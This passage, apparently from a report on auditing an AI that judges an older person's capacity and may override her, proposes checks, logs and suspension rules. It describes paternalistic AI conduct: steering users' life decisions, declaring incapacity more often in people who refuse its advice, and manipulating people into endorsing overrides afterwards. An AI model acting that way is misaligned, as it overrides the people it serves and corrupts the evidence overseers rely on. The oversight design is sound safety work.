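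Research on other psychiatric judgments suggests two further checks. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated transcripts of three simulated interviews, and 108 early-career clinicians rated the videos. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while models more often answered "not assessable", even for items that a transcript could settle (19.4% against 11.4%). An audit should count "cannot tell" answers separately and confirm that the system then presumes capacity. It should also check whether models that sound modest decide consistently. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts on how much support to give people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models claimed more intellectual humility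 than the experts did, but this was unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of paternalism in ordinary assistants. It tested 25 models on six behaviours that support people's ability to shape their own lives, using 500 simulated user messages per behaviour. One language model wrote and screened the messages, and another scored the replies by deducting points from ten.

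Two of the six behaviours are relevant to Ruth. In one set of messages, a user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. Models earned points for leaving the decision to the user. The average score was 39.2%, ranging from 17.8% for xAI's models to 59.5% for Anthropic's. A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. In another set, the user holds a very unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must choose between that value and something conventional like money. Models earned points for working with the user's value instead of steering them towards the conventional option. The average score was 42.1%, and Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%.

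So the models that were best at handing decisions back were worst at accepting odd reasons for them. Such an AI might tell Ruth that the choice is hers and then keep arguing with her about the neighbours' children. A single score for respecting autonomy would hide this difference, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a score to maximise.

The benchmark is limited evidence about capacity checks. Each test was a single message in English, the models tested are now old, and none of them could override anyone. People also disagree about what good answers look like. In a check with 468 crowdworkers, the scoring model's scores agreed more closely with the average human score than individual workers' scores did with the average of the other workers' scores.

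### What to log after release

An audit can also go out of date. Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% on another behaviour in the benchmark, declining to act as a user's partner or professional adviser, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. One model asked clarifying questions much less often once an instruction to act as a helpful assistant was added. The developer should therefore repeat the matched tests whenever the model or its instructions change, including some unpublished cases. Between tests, somebody outside the company should be able to read a log that the AI can't edit.

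| What to compare | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, by whether the person agreed with the AI | More findings among people who refused | Confusion made some people refuse |
| Assessments per person, including unfinished ones | A finding after several passes | The person's capacity fluctuates |
| Time of day | Findings cluster in the evening | Emergencies happened then |
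| Users' ability over time | Faster decline than in similar people without the AI | Frailer people chose to have one |
| Appeals | Many succeed, or hardly anyone appeals | Few findings were wrong |
| Overrides later regretted or endorsed | People tell outsiders that they regret them | A sound decision turned out badly |

Suppose the AI finds incapacity in 18% of the people it assesses who refused its advice and 10% of those who agreed. Independent assessors, who don't know what the AI recommended, then see a random sample of both groups and find incapacity in 12% of those who refused and 10% of those who agreed. Differences between the groups might explain 2 points of the AI's 8-point gap, and the developer has to account for the other 6. The figures on users' ability also provide evidence for the counterfactual rule.

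Appeal results are easy to misread. If 20 of 1,000 people found incapable appeal and 10 win, the developer could report that only 1% of findings were overturned, even though half of the appeals succeeded and nobody has checked the other 980 findings. An outside assessor should re-examine a random sample of the unappealed findings soon after they are made, before the person's condition changes much.

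Later endorsement is the weakest of these measures, because the AI can influence what people come to think. Sharma and colleagues identified Claude users who had adopted false beliefs. Most of them expressed no regret, though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Users who had sent messages Claude drafted often regretted it immediately. Regret may depend on whether the person can still see what went wrong. Replacing users' opinions with an automated rating would not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

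A person's later endorsement of a move can be weak evidence that the move was right. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the people an AI rightly moves say afterwards that they are glad, and that 90% of those it wrongly moves say the same because it has spent months telling them how well they have settled in. If the chance that a given move was right starts at 50%, hearing that the person is glad raises it only to 51%, while hearing that she regrets the move lowers it to 33%. Regret is therefore worth investigating even when it is rare.

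The developer can make endorsement more informative by having someone from outside the house ask the questions, and by asking Ruth beforehand what would make a move a success or a failure. If she said she would mind most about losing her neighbours, the interviewer can ask whether she still sees them. The developer should count people who have died or can no longer answer as unknown, since leaving them out could make the overrides look better than they were.

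Before release, the developer should also publish which results will suspend the AI's power to act on findings of incapacity. One example is an unexplained gap of 5 points between people who refuse and people who agree. During a suspension, the AI could still offer help, call an ambulance and refer people to an assessor.
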